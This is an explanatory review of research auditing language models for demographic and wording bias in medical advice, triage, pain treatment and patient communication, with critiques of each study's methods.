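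A study can miss a real difference, so the researchers also calculated how large a difference they could have missed. The result is reassuring for pain ratings, because on the Q-Pain cases they could rule out any difference much larger than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale.

For opioids, the first part of the study, which covered four models and the six drafted cases, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Real gaps between patients can be smaller. Esther Chen and colleagues (2008) found that 45% of women and 56% of men with acute abdominal pain got an opioid in an emergency department, a gap of 11 points. The 50 Q-Pain cases gave tighter limits, with 229 of 238 comparisons ruling out a difference of more than 10 points in how often the model offered an opioid.

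The Q-Pain cases are also limited because the expert's answer in all 50 was to offer a low dose of an opioid. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to White men at least 95% of the time, so those configurations could hardly offer one more often to any other group. The cases also can't be used to test whether a model wrongly withholds opioids from some groups when the decision is close, or wrongly gives them when it should refuse.

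The choice of model affected the advice far more than the patient's race did. For a White man with the same problems, Google's Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. Even two copies of Gemma, one compressed to run on a local computer and the other served at higher precision by an outside company, differed by about 25 percentage points. If clinics that serve different groups buy different tools, their patients could get unequal advice even if no tool's advice depends on race. An audit of a single tool would not detect this.

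### Checking answers against what happened to patients

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas used records of real patients whose later condition was known, so they could check which answer was right. An audit that only compares answers can't show this.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (UT Southwestern, 2026) describes a test of three open-source models on emergency records from two academic hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts and Stanford in California. Each pair of records came from two patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, but only one of them later got worse. The models had to predict which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should be seen first. Given only clinical information, all three did well above chance.

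The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who had deteriorated and counted how often the model switched its choice to the other patient. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. Young and Matthews, who summarise the study, also list homelessness, substance use and age as harmful details. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harm.

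Rates of about 9% are within the range of noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured in other models. But noise should also have affected the versions that mentioned race or insurance, and those showed no consistent harm, so chance is not a good explanation for the results for the other versions.

Stigmatising phrases did more harm than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of this effect may come from a change in facts, because the examples that UT Southwestern gives differ in more than tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which are different medical situations that a triage nurse would want to tell apart.

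The check against outcomes is also limited, because a harmful switch shows that the model was wrong about one patient but doesn't establish that a history of frequent visits is a misleading predictor across all patients. The models chose between only two people at a time, whereas a nurse has to rank a full waiting room, and nobody used the models' answers in care.

Race could still matter indirectly. If notes about Black patients mention drug use or repeat visits more often, a model could move Black patients down the queue even if it gives no weight to the word "Black".

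### Open-source models and the triage of children

Hospitals can run open-source models on their own computers, which keeps patient data on site. In October 2026, Aljohani and colleagues audited ten such models on the triage of children, using 352 real emergency visits. Each model rated a visit from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The researchers then added one line about the patient, such as "Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", and had the models rate the visit again. The prompt instructed the models not to consider race, language, insurance, housing or similar facts.

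The researchers first ran each unaltered case five times through ten models, at settings meant to remove randomness. Seven models gave the same answers every time, and two almost always did. The tenth, a small medical model, gave five matching answers in only 3.7% of cases, so the researchers dropped it from the audit.

Adding a line about race or language changed the urgency in 19.2% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from Alibaba. It did so in 71.7% of cases for one of the larger versions of MedGemma, which Google built for medicine, so neither size nor medical training prevented these changes. The rate was 4.6% for a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the team had trained further on triage cases. This copy still responded to added clinical information, since a line saying that the child was having a seizure raised the urgency every time.

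These figures include the effect of adding any line to the prompt, because the team compared each answer with one for a child whose race the prompt did not mention. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, adding "White" changed 15.9% of ratings, "Hispanic" 15.6%, "Asian" 17.9% and "Non-Hispanic Black" 19.0%. Most of the change evidently came from mentioning race, whichever race it was. That is a serious fault in a triage tool, particularly one told to disregard race, but it is mainly a lack of reliability rather than racial bias.

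Language had a clearer effect. Stating that the patient spoke English made the same model's rating less urgent in 14.2% of cases and more urgent in 4.8%. Stating that the patient needed an interpreter made it less urgent in 8.8% and more urgent in 17.1%. A clinician could defend this extra caution when communication might be difficult, and it would probably shorten the patient's wait.

### Why the results conflict

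The studies disagree most visibly about homelessness, where they differ even on the direction of the effect.

| Audit | What the models decided | Effect of mentioning homelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Whether an emergency patient needs a mental health assessment | GPT-4o recommended it much more often |
| Tessler and colleagues | Whether a dizzy patient needs a mental health referral | Recommended 7.7 points less often |
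| Aljohani and colleagues | How urgent a child's case is | Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency in 15.6% of cases, against 0.6% for stable housing |
| UT Southwestern | Which of two patients should go first | Some patients who later deteriorated lost priority |

Both the models and the decisions differed. An association between homelessness and mental illness could make a model more likely to suggest a psychiatric assessment and less likely to treat a physical complaint as serious. The first would count as more care and the second as less, though both could have the same cause. The association would not explain why homeless patients with dizziness got fewer mental health referrals, which no one has yet explained.

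The type of decision matters for race and sex as well. In the pain audit, the clinical facts of the Q-Pain cases accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in a model's pain ratings, leaving little for identity to explain. In EQUITRIAGE, an earlier triage audit by the same two researchers, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers in five commercial models. Combinations of features may also have different effects from single ones. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined emergency triage and reported gaps between groups defined by both sex and race.

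The studies also differ in the patient they use for comparison. Omar, Tessler and Aljohani and their colleagues compared each identity with a patient whose identity was not stated, while Young and Matthews compared everyone with a White man. If a model reacts to any mention of identity, the first kind of audit will show an effect for every group and the second may show none. Comparing groups with each other is more informative about equity. Results can also differ depending on whether a label or a name identifies the group.

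An audit that reports raw flip rates, or every p-value below 0.05, will also find more bias than one that subtracts noise and corrects for the number of tests. Some of the apparent conflict would probably disappear if all the teams analysed their data the same way. However, strict corrections make it easier to miss small differences that are real.

Models may also have improved. Logé and colleagues (2021), who created the Q-Pain cases, found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment depending on the patient's race and gender. Cameron Young and colleagues (2025), a separate group from Young and Matthews, gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real hospital cases involving pain and found no effect of race or sex. The 2026 audit found no detectable disadvantage on the original Q-Pain cases. These results are consistent with progress on explicit racial bias in pain treatment, but that progress does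 not extend to homelessness or psychiatric history, which still had harmful effects in 2026.

### How old are the models in these audits?

Most of the evidence comes from models that are no longer the best available. For the earlier version of their paper, Omar and colleagues collected answers in September 2024 from models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2. Aljohani and colleagues published in October 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier.

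The pain audit is the most current. Young and Matthews collected the models' answers in November 2026 and included Beam, an open model that Reflection AI had released the month before. The commercial models they tested, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were older and smaller, all dating from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released much stronger models since. These may show less bias or more, and their predecessors' results are a poor guide because models of the same age differ so much.

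Hospitals don't always use the newest models, so an audit of an older model can still be relevant to a clinic, but only if the clinic runs that model and the audit used the clinic's own settings and instructions. Emory changed the model behind its draft replies in April 2026, which would have made any earlier audit of those drafts out of date.

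## Does the wording of a message or a medical note change the advice?

In tests, it often does. Models have given different advice about the same symptoms after researchers changed only the tone, the spacing or the capital letters. A single sentence expressing doubt about the patient has led models to recommend less intensive treatment. These effects vary greatly between models, and some changes in wording lead models to recommend more care.

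Wording matters for equity because different groups of patients write differently. In the Massachusetts portal study, disadvantaged patients more often sent short messages, and staff passed fewer short messages on to doctors. A model whose advice varies with writing style could treat these patients differently even when the text doesn't state their race, income or education. An audit that changes only the patient's stated identity would miss this.

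### Typos, extra spaces and tone

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested the effect of wording at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They used 147 health questions from a Reddit forum and 61 invented cancer cases, each with a short medical record and a message from the patient. They left out cases in which the patient's sex was medically relevant, then made nine altered copies of each remaining case:

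- Two copies swapped or removed the patient's gender.
- Two changed the tone. The "uncertain" version added hedges such as "maybe", and the "colourful" version added exclamations and words such as "really".
- Five contained mechanical edits: typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks in place of full stops, all capitals, or all lower case.

The edits were meant to imitate particular groups of patients. Typos and stray spaces, for example, represented people with limited English or little experience with computers. The imitation is crude because people learning English don't make mistakes in randomly chosen letters.

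GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med replied to every version. The team extracted three decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The team also ran the original messages again to measure how much the decisions varied when the wording stayed the same.

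On average, advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often after an edit than after a simple rerun. The colourful tone had the largest effect, at 12.9 points, but even putting everything in lower case added 6.0 points. Switches towards managing at home rose by 4.6 points. In cases where the team had doctors' answers, wrong switches of this kind rose by 4.1 points.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9% increase in advice to manage at home, but the paper's figure of about 7 points counts changes in both directions. The paper also reports that overall accuracy did not change, so the edits must have corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. In the MIT article, Gourabathina argues that the direction of an error still matters, because missing a necessary visit does much more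 harm than recommending an unnecessary one.

After most edits, the models wrongly advised women against a visit more often than they did men. Gourabathina and colleagues found similar gaps when they removed gender from the messages and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed, so the models may respond to remaining clues about gender in the text. However, the men and women had different medical problems, which could explain part of the gap.

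The team separately tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases written in the style of medical exams. Gender changes and mechanical edits lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the model read the full case and 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient. These drops are almost the same, although the paper describes the problem as worse in conversation.

### Do people react to wording as much as models do?

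If doctors also change their advice when a message is reworded, the new wording may carry useful information. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 36 medical students and four models to make the same three decisions about 800 texts, with three students reading each text. The texts included 500 original and altered versions of 100 patient messages, with changes to gender or tone.

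The paper concludes that models are more sensitive to gender and style than people are. Its evidence is a measure called mutual information, which captures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one:

mutual information = sum of P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here *a* is the answer to the original, *b* is the answer to the altered version, and the sum covers every combination of "yes" and "no". The paper treats a higher score as a sign of more stable decisions.

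This measure is a poor test of the claim because a model that never changes its answers can get either the lowest or the highest possible score. If it answers "no" to every message in both versions, the probability of "no" both times is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, which is the lowest score. It gets the highest score if it answers "yes" to half the messages. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so they would have scored low even if the wording had no effect.

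The other 300 texts produced a clearer result. They presented 100 cases in three forms: the original description, a simulated conversation between doctor and patient, and a model's summary of that conversation. Students reading the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often and medical resources about 20% less often, while the models' overall rates barely changed. The summaries may have left out important facts. If so, a model's summary could reduce the care a patient receives even when a person makes the final decision.

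### Ten physicians and five models

In September 2026, the MIT group published a larger comparison, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They produced 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases by changing or removing the patient's gender or changing the tone. They changed the tone only in Reddit posts and messages from cancer patients, which gave 295 scenarios with a colourful tone and 295 with an uncertain one.

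Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience annotated 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians judged each scenario, giving 7,356 annotations, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. Five models gave 226,191 responses to the full set. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority judgment of the three physicians who had read the original version.

GPT-4o was correct 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than the individual physicians (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the cases used a colourful tone. The changes in wording were mild. In one example, arms that "sometimes hurt" became arms that "really sometimes hurt".

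The table shows how the colourful tone changed accuracy, averaged over the three decisions and rounded to whole percentage points. The last column leaves out messages for which the physicians' majority decision also changed.

| Who answered | All messages | Messages where the physicians' decision stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −5 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −5 | −4 |
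| MedGemma 27B | −4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −13 | −14 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −16 | −15 |

Physicians also did worse on the colourful messages, losing 5 points of accuracy. Some of their drop comes from the scoring, because each physician's vote helped decide the correct answer for the originals but not for the altered versions. Even against the full 5 points, GPT-4o lost about twice as much accuracy and Qwen three times as much. Llama lost no more than the physicians. MedGemma was fairly stable, but it was the least accurate model on the original cases.

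The Reddit posts, written in patients' own words, were the hardest cases for the physicians and for every model, even before any rewriting.

The study gives limited support to the earlier finding about women. Most differences in accuracy between female and male patients were small enough to be due to chance. The main exception was MedGemma, which was 8.5 points less accurate for female patients when deciding whether they needed a visit.

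### Did the rewrites change the medical facts?

The main objection to these studies is that a rewrite may change the medical information in a message as well as its style. A patient who says they "might have" diarrhoea is reporting something different from one who says they have it, so a model that gives them different advice may be correct to do so.

The mechanical edits in the 2025 study are the best answer to this objection. Putting a message in lower case removes no medical information, yet it changed the advice more often than rerunning the unedited message did. For the tone changes, the team could only keep the edits small, leave the record unchanged and check the results by hand. *MedPerturb* dealt with the problem by comparing models with people who read the same altered text.

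*Sense and Sensitivity* repeated its analysis using only cases in which the majority of physicians made the same decision about both versions. This removed between 12% and 26% of the colourful-tone messages, depending on the decision. GPT-4o's original 10-point drop shrank by about half in the remaining messages, so much of it came from messages that physicians also judged differently between versions. The drops for Qwen and DeepSeek hardly changed.

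This analysis shows that models change their advice in cases where physicians don't. It can't show how much more consistent physicians are in general, because the researchers selected cases in which physicians had been consistent. Gourabathina and colleagues also accept that two messages can differ medically even if they lead to the same yes-or-no decision.

Another weakness is that language models wrote the tone changes in all three studies (Llama 3 8B in the 2025 studies and GPT-4o in the 2026 study). The results show how models react to another model's imitation of an anxious or emotional patient, and real patients may write differently. Researchers can sometimes use real messages instead. *Script Gap* (2025) uses messages sent to a maternal health organisation to compare triage of Indian-language messages written in native and Roman scripts.

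In the newest study, *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), researchers concluded that the style of a patient's account did not alter the diagnosis. They used 400 real cases from a hospital in Shanghai, each rewritten in six styles, including everyday words in broken sentences, dialect, and precise medical terms. The test took 115,200 model calls.

That study differs from the MIT work in that the researchers rewrote only the patient's complaint and the history of the current illness. Every version therefore kept the same physical examination findings, which could lead a model to the right diagnosis however the patient described the problem. A first message to a clinic includes no such findings. As with stated identity in the dizziness audit, wording probably matters most when a model has little other information, although the older models in the 2025 study lost accuracy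 even on full written cases.

### Do models recommend too much care or too little?

The 2025 study drew attention to care that models might withhold. *Sense and Sensitivity* found that most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that altered wording often made this worse. The students in *MedPerturb* also recommended managing at home about 37% more often than the models did.

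A cautious model can still fail to recommend care that a particular patient needs. In one case from *Sense and Sensitivity*, a patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When a rewrite made the patient sound less sure, all five models added a test or other resource that the physicians considered unnecessary. In another case, a cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. The rewrite mentioned "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit or further resources such as tests, although the physicians thought the patient needed both in either version.

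The same tool can make both kinds of error often. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. It still underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies.

*BayesBench* (2026) tested whether models can correct for the way patients describe their symptoms, using simulated patients, some of whom exaggerated their symptoms or played them down. Models could infer how a patient was communicating, but they did not reliably use this to judge how urgent the case really was. This could be dangerous for someone who describes a serious problem calmly.

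Too much care can also be unfair. An unnecessary appointment costs more for someone who loses a day's pay or has poor insurance, and it takes a slot that another patient may need. But none of these studies linked a real patient group's writing style to more or less care. They show how unequal treatment could arise, but not which groups it would harm.

### When a doctor's note doubts the patient

Models that summarise records or suggest treatment also process what clinicians have written about a patient. Huang, Zhou and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested whether stigmatising language in these notes changes a model's advice (*Artificial Intolerance*, May 2026). They wrote notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Clinical experts designed the notes, so this study did not depend on rewrites by a model.

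Each neutral note had stigmatising versions with up to 21 changes, divided equally between doubt, blame and insulting descriptions. These examples come from the notes about a man with sickle cell disease, who has come to the emergency department (ED) in severe pain:

| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatising wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
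| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Insulting description | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each chose one of four treatments. For the man with sickle cell disease, the options ranged from the non-opioid ketorolac to a large dose of the strong opioid hydromorphone. The least intensive option scored 0, the two middle options scored 50, and the most intensive scored 100. The researchers ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum.

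Stigmatising language moved all nine models towards less intensive treatment. A single stigmatising sentence lowered scores significantly, and more sentences lowered them further. Language expressing doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Among the conditions, the effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which no laboratory test or scan can confirm.

Huang and colleagues also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race, producing 128 versions of every note. These details had much less effect than the stigmatising language. This result agrees with the audits that found little effect from race alone but a larger effect from details such as a psychiatric history.

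The models also completed a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes, including respect for the patient and whether the patient was likely to exaggerate. Scores fell in every model and for every condition, even in some cases where the choice of treatment stayed fairly stable. These answers don't show that a model has attitudes of its own, but a model that gives them might also write a colder reply to the patient, which the study did not test.

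Here too, some changes in wording also changed medical facts, although the researchers kept vital signs and laboratory results identical. "Sometimes" needing extra oxycodone is different from "frequently" overusing it, and only the stigmatising version mentions running out early. A careful doctor might consider these differences when choosing an opioid dose. But phrases that express doubt usually change fewer facts, and they had the largest effect on treatment, so factual differences are unlikely to explain the whole result.

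The scores measure how much care a model recommended, so a lower score does not always mean worse care. For the patient with obesity and knee pain, the most intensive option was a scan plus a referral to a surgeon, which not everyone with knee pain needs. The study had no patient outcomes to show which choice was best.

The paper concludes that models "inherit and exacerbate" human bias, but the experiment supports only "inherit". Earlier studies found that doctors also choose less aggressive treatment after reading stigmatising notes. Huang and colleagues did not test doctors on the same notes, so they can't show that models react more strongly than doctors do.

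Stigmatising language would widen a gap between groups only if clinicians used it more about some groups than others. Huang and colleagues cite work by Beach and colleagues (2025) on racial bias in how clinicians judge patients' credibility in medical records. If clinicians express more doubt in their notes about Black patients, race could indirectly affect a model's treatment advice, as it could in triage.

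## Are replies and instructions written differently for different patients?

Replies and instructions sometimes differ between patients, but in most tests, changing only a patient's race or sex barely altered how readable the text was or how positive it sounded. Changing the patient's stated education did alter the reading level. The clearest recent finding is that models sometimes attribute a person's distress to being Black, transgender or an immigrant when nothing in the message connects the two.

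Replies to different patients can differ even when the recommended treatment is the same. Two drafts may both tell a patient to stay at home, while only one explains which symptoms should prompt a call. An audit that records only the decision would count the drafts as equal.

### Two replies to one question

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is safe with it. Both replies below are invented.

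- The prompt says the patient has a university degree: "Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure and, combined with lisinopril, can damage your kidneys. Acetaminophen is often a safer choice. If you need ibuprofen for more than two days, contact us first so we can check your kidneys."
- The prompt says the patient left school at 16: "Do not take ibuprofen. It is bad for you. Ask your family to help you choose a safe pill."

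The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The graduate's reply has 38 words, 3 sentences and 60 syllables, a reading grade of 8.0. The school-leaver's has 19 words, 3 sentences and 24 syllables, a grade of 1.8. Health organisations recommend about sixth grade for patient materials, so the school-leaver's reply scores better on the formula. But it leaves out the reason, the safer drug and the offer of a kidney check, and is written as if the patient can't choose a painkiller alone. Drug names account for 18 of the 60 syllables in the graduate's reply, so information the patient needs raises its grade.

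Other common measures have blind spots too.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Length of sentences and words | The school-leaver's reply names no safer drug |
| Sentiment | How positive, negative or opinionated the words are | "Ask your family" is patronising but contains no negative word |
| Length | Number of words | Whether the missing words mattered |
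| Empathy rating | How warm and understanding a rater finds the reply | A warmer reply could still leave out the kidney check |
| Topics covered | Whether the reply mentions an alternative or a warning | Whether the information is correct and clear |

Empathy ratings also depend heavily on the rater. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write speeches telling invented patients their diagnosis, then had both models rate the speeches. The two models' ratings agreed poorly. On a three-point scale, GPT-4o scored emotional warmth about 0.3 points higher than Claude did.

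Four members of the research team also rated some of GPT-4o's speeches and found those for African women less warm than those for European women, a difference that neither model detected. However, the raters could see the prompts, so they knew which group each patient belonged to, and the sample was small.

Patients and professionals can also disagree about replies. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated replies reworded by models close to the maximum for trust and tone, while experts rated no model above physicians for accuracy.

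### Reading level and tone

The most direct test of whether a patient's race affects the instructions found no clear effect. In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, to write discharge instructions from the records of 100 hospital encounters with patients who had HIV. Each model received every record four times, with only the patient's race or ethnicity changed (African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White). The models were instructed not to mention race or ethnicity.

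Sentiment, reading level and the most frequent words did not differ significantly between the groups in any model. The only significant difference was in how often GPT-4 named things such as organisations and places (p = 0.047). No pair of groups differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

This result is stronger evidence against large differences than against small ones. The statistical tests treated the four versions of each record as unrelated, so variation between the patients' illnesses could have hidden a slight effect of race. Comparing the versions within each record would have been more sensitive. One stereotyped sentence in a hundred sets of instructions would also hardly change the averages. Hanna and colleagues warn about the small sample and the indirect measures, and all four models are now old.

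Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, did find differences in reading level. They had Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, answer 500 medical questions for each of 84 patient profiles, which combined four age groups, three sexes (female, male and intersex) and seven ethnic groups. The answers had an average grade level of 22.5 for male profiles, 22.7 for female and 24.6 for intersex. Answers for American Indian or Alaska Native profiles were the hardest to read in all five medical categories, and those for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander profiles were nearly as hard to read.

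These grades are strangely high, since grade 22 implies ten years of study after high school, far more than ordinary medical advice requires. List formatting may explain part of this. If the software detects sentence endings only by punctuation, a list of eight five-word items without full stops counts as one 40-word sentence. Sentence length then adds 15.6 to the grade, compared with about 2 if every item ends in a full stop. Intersex and Indigenous profiles also received longer answers, so they may have received more lists rather than harder wording. The paper reports no check for this.

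The comparison was also less strict than in a counterfactual audit, because the researchers generated a separate set of questions for each profile. But with so many questions, chance differences between the sets should mostly average out. The study is a reason to test other models for these groups, which most audits leave out, but it is weak evidence about the text patients receive today.

Education more plausibly affects reading level. In the study by Yao and colleagues, Claude's speeches averaged a grade 6.8 reading level for patients with at most a high school diploma and 12.1 for those with a medical degree. GPT-4o's averages were 8.3 and 11.2. Gender and region of origin made little difference.

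Text written at the same difficult level for every patient can still be unfair, because it excludes the people who read least well. The two models mostly wrote at grade levels 9 to 13 across five readability formulas. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?*, replies that GPT-5 and Claude wrote without special instructions were also harder to read than physicians' replies.

### What the text includes and leaves out

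Comparing topics can reveal differences that reading scores miss. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for nursing care plans for one invented case, a heart patient who insults a nurse after failed attempts to insert a drip. They varied the patient's age, sex, income, education and urban or rural home to create 96 profiles, and generated 100 plans for each.

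Nearly all of the 9,600 plans covered communication and emotional support. Other topics varied:

- Plans for patients aged 65 or over were 62% more likely to include family support than plans for those aged 30 to 49.
- Plans for rural patients were 23% more likely to include it than plans for urban patients.
- Plans for women were 10% less likely than plans for men to cover safety and risk control.
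- Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than plans for high-income patients to suggest changes to the surroundings.

Two experienced cardiology nurses then rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.47, but men's plans scored 0.34 points higher for safety than women's. This might be because women's plans included safety content less often. Urban patients' plans scored 0.22 points higher than rural patients' plans for completeness but 0.09 points lower for safety. Low-income patients' plans scored 0.33 points higher for completeness than middle-income patients' plans.

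Bai and colleagues' results don't support their general conclusion that plans for socially advantaged groups were less safe. The urban difference was tiny, high income had no significant effect on safety, and men's plans scored higher. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that nurses found the plans for poorer patients more complete and easier to apply because GPT-4 made them shorter and more "paternalistic". The large number of plans makes the averages precise, but all of them concern the same case, an angry patient, and the pattern might be different for someone with diabetes.

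A model can also leave out the same information for every patient. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about a ten-year-old's risk of obesity without stating the child's race, income or home. The models included GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3. Two paediatric physicians scored 126 answers and found no stigmatising language. But the share of answers that mentioned a social cause, such as access to food or parents' working hours, ranged from 0% for GLM-4.7 to 39% for Qwen 3.5. Advice to cook fresh meals and play outside is of little use to a family with no grocery shop or safe park nearby.

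The researchers also described two children, said that "all other conditions are equal", and asked the models which child was at higher risk. When both children had the same risk factor, such as too little sleep, the models chose the low-income child over the high-income one in 40 of 42 decisions. Six of the seven models usually chose a Black child over a White one, while ChatGPT always rated the two as equal.

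Obesity is more common among poor and Black children in the US. Whether the models were wrong depends on what "all other conditions" includes. If the children also have the same neighbourhood, food and medical care, there is much less reason to expect a difference. Parents rarely ask a chatbot to rank two children, so these answers reveal an association that could influence advice, but they don't show that it does.

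### Explaining distress by identity

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024), a study of mental health support, raised concern that models write less kindly to some groups. The researchers had GPT-4 answer Reddit posts and used software to score the replies for empathy. Replies to people whom GPT-4 inferred to be Black scored 2% to 13% lower than replies to people whose race it could not infer. However, the posts differed, so their content could explain the gap. When the researchers changed only the cues to race and gender in 11 posts, the empathy scores of GPT-4's replies varied little.

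Later studies have had mixed results. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Sabri and colleagues, 2025) found that empathy in four families of models varied substantially with the user's stated culture, age and gender. Some of the differences were in the kind of empathy shown. In one example, a reply to a woman from a Confucian culture drew more on her culture, while a reply to a man from an English-speaking culture focused on solving the problem.

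The largest recent test is *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), in which Goel, Nguyen and colleagues used 1,307 social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or loneliness that did not mention the writer's identity. They added one sentence to the start of each, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm straight", and collected replies from six models. On the posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, each model recognised the risk and gave crisis contacts at almost the same rate for marginalised and majority identities.

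The explanations for the distress differed more. On one set of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 8.7% of replies when the writer stated a marginalised identity (34% for immigrants) and in 0.3% when the writer stated a majority one. One post described recent surgery, worries about rent and relationship problems. When the writer said "I'm White", the reply mentioned "financial worries". When the writer said "I'm an immigrant", the same model replaced that with "your immigration status".

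Another model labelled which replies made such attributions, and a researcher who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 49. The effect varied across models, and Phi-4-mini almost never made them. Goel and colleagues suggest that gaps in the quality of support may have shrunk as models developed, but they can't confirm this because they did not repeat Gabriel's empathy scoring.

A smaller study, *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in ChatGPT 5.3. The researchers submitted 50 real mental health questions in three versions, running each version three times. ChatGPT mentioned the person's identity in at least one run for 39 of the 50 questions from LGBTQIA+ people, and for 2 from straight people. The practical guidance was broadly similar. The researchers judged the attention to identity unnecessary in only nine cases.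 In one, a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, and ChatGPT suggested that he might have used humour "as a social shield".

### When does tailoring become stereotyping?

Writing differently for different people is part of good care. It becomes unfair when, because of a patient's group, the text gives them fewer facts or choices, or tells them something about their life that they never said. The invented reply to the school-leaver is unfair in this sense. Adding a helpline for transgender people to an otherwise complete reply is generally fair, because the reader gains an option they can ignore. In Goel's study, models offered identity-specific services in 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers but in fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants, whose distress they most often blamed on identity.

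A pattern across a population can't explain why one particular person is distressed, though the model's guess may still be right. Discrimination does harm mental health, and a person may feel understood when a reply acknowledges it. The model can ask whether being an immigrant has anything to do with the problem, which leaves the explanation to the patient.

A simpler reply meets a stated need when a patient writes "please use short words", but it relies on a guess when the model has been told only that the patient left school early. That patient may have managed diabetes for thirty years and know the vocabulary well, while a professor who has just received a cancer diagnosis may want short sentences. Using plain language for everyone, with more detail on request, would avoid the guess, but the plain version must keep the same warnings and choices.

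Language models can also be condescending to users described as less educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models short user biographies followed by science and general knowledge questions. About 44% of Claude Opus's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. The model is now old, the questions were not requests for medical advice, and the researchers accept that some of their biographies were caricatures. Still, the refused topics included anatomy and women's health.

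Knowing a user's condition isn't enough to know what advice they want. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), six models gave more cautious advice about social situations after users said they were autistic, often suggesting that they avoid the situation. Autistic adults found this advice helpful or patronising depending on what they were trying to do.

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) proposes that identity should affect an answer only when the user wants it to. This is sensible but hard to apply when software adds details from a medical record or an earlier chat that the patient didn't choose to include. The patient's own messages may be a better guide than demographic details. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), models stereotyped users when given demographic profiles, and real conversation history partly offset this, most of all where the stereotyping was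 worst.

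## Do the tools work as well across languages, accents and interpreters?

They do not. In one hospital's test, software translated discharge instructions into Spanish about as safely as professionals did, but its Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali translations had far more errors that could affect care. Newer language models may have closed part of this gap. The evidence on accented English is mixed.

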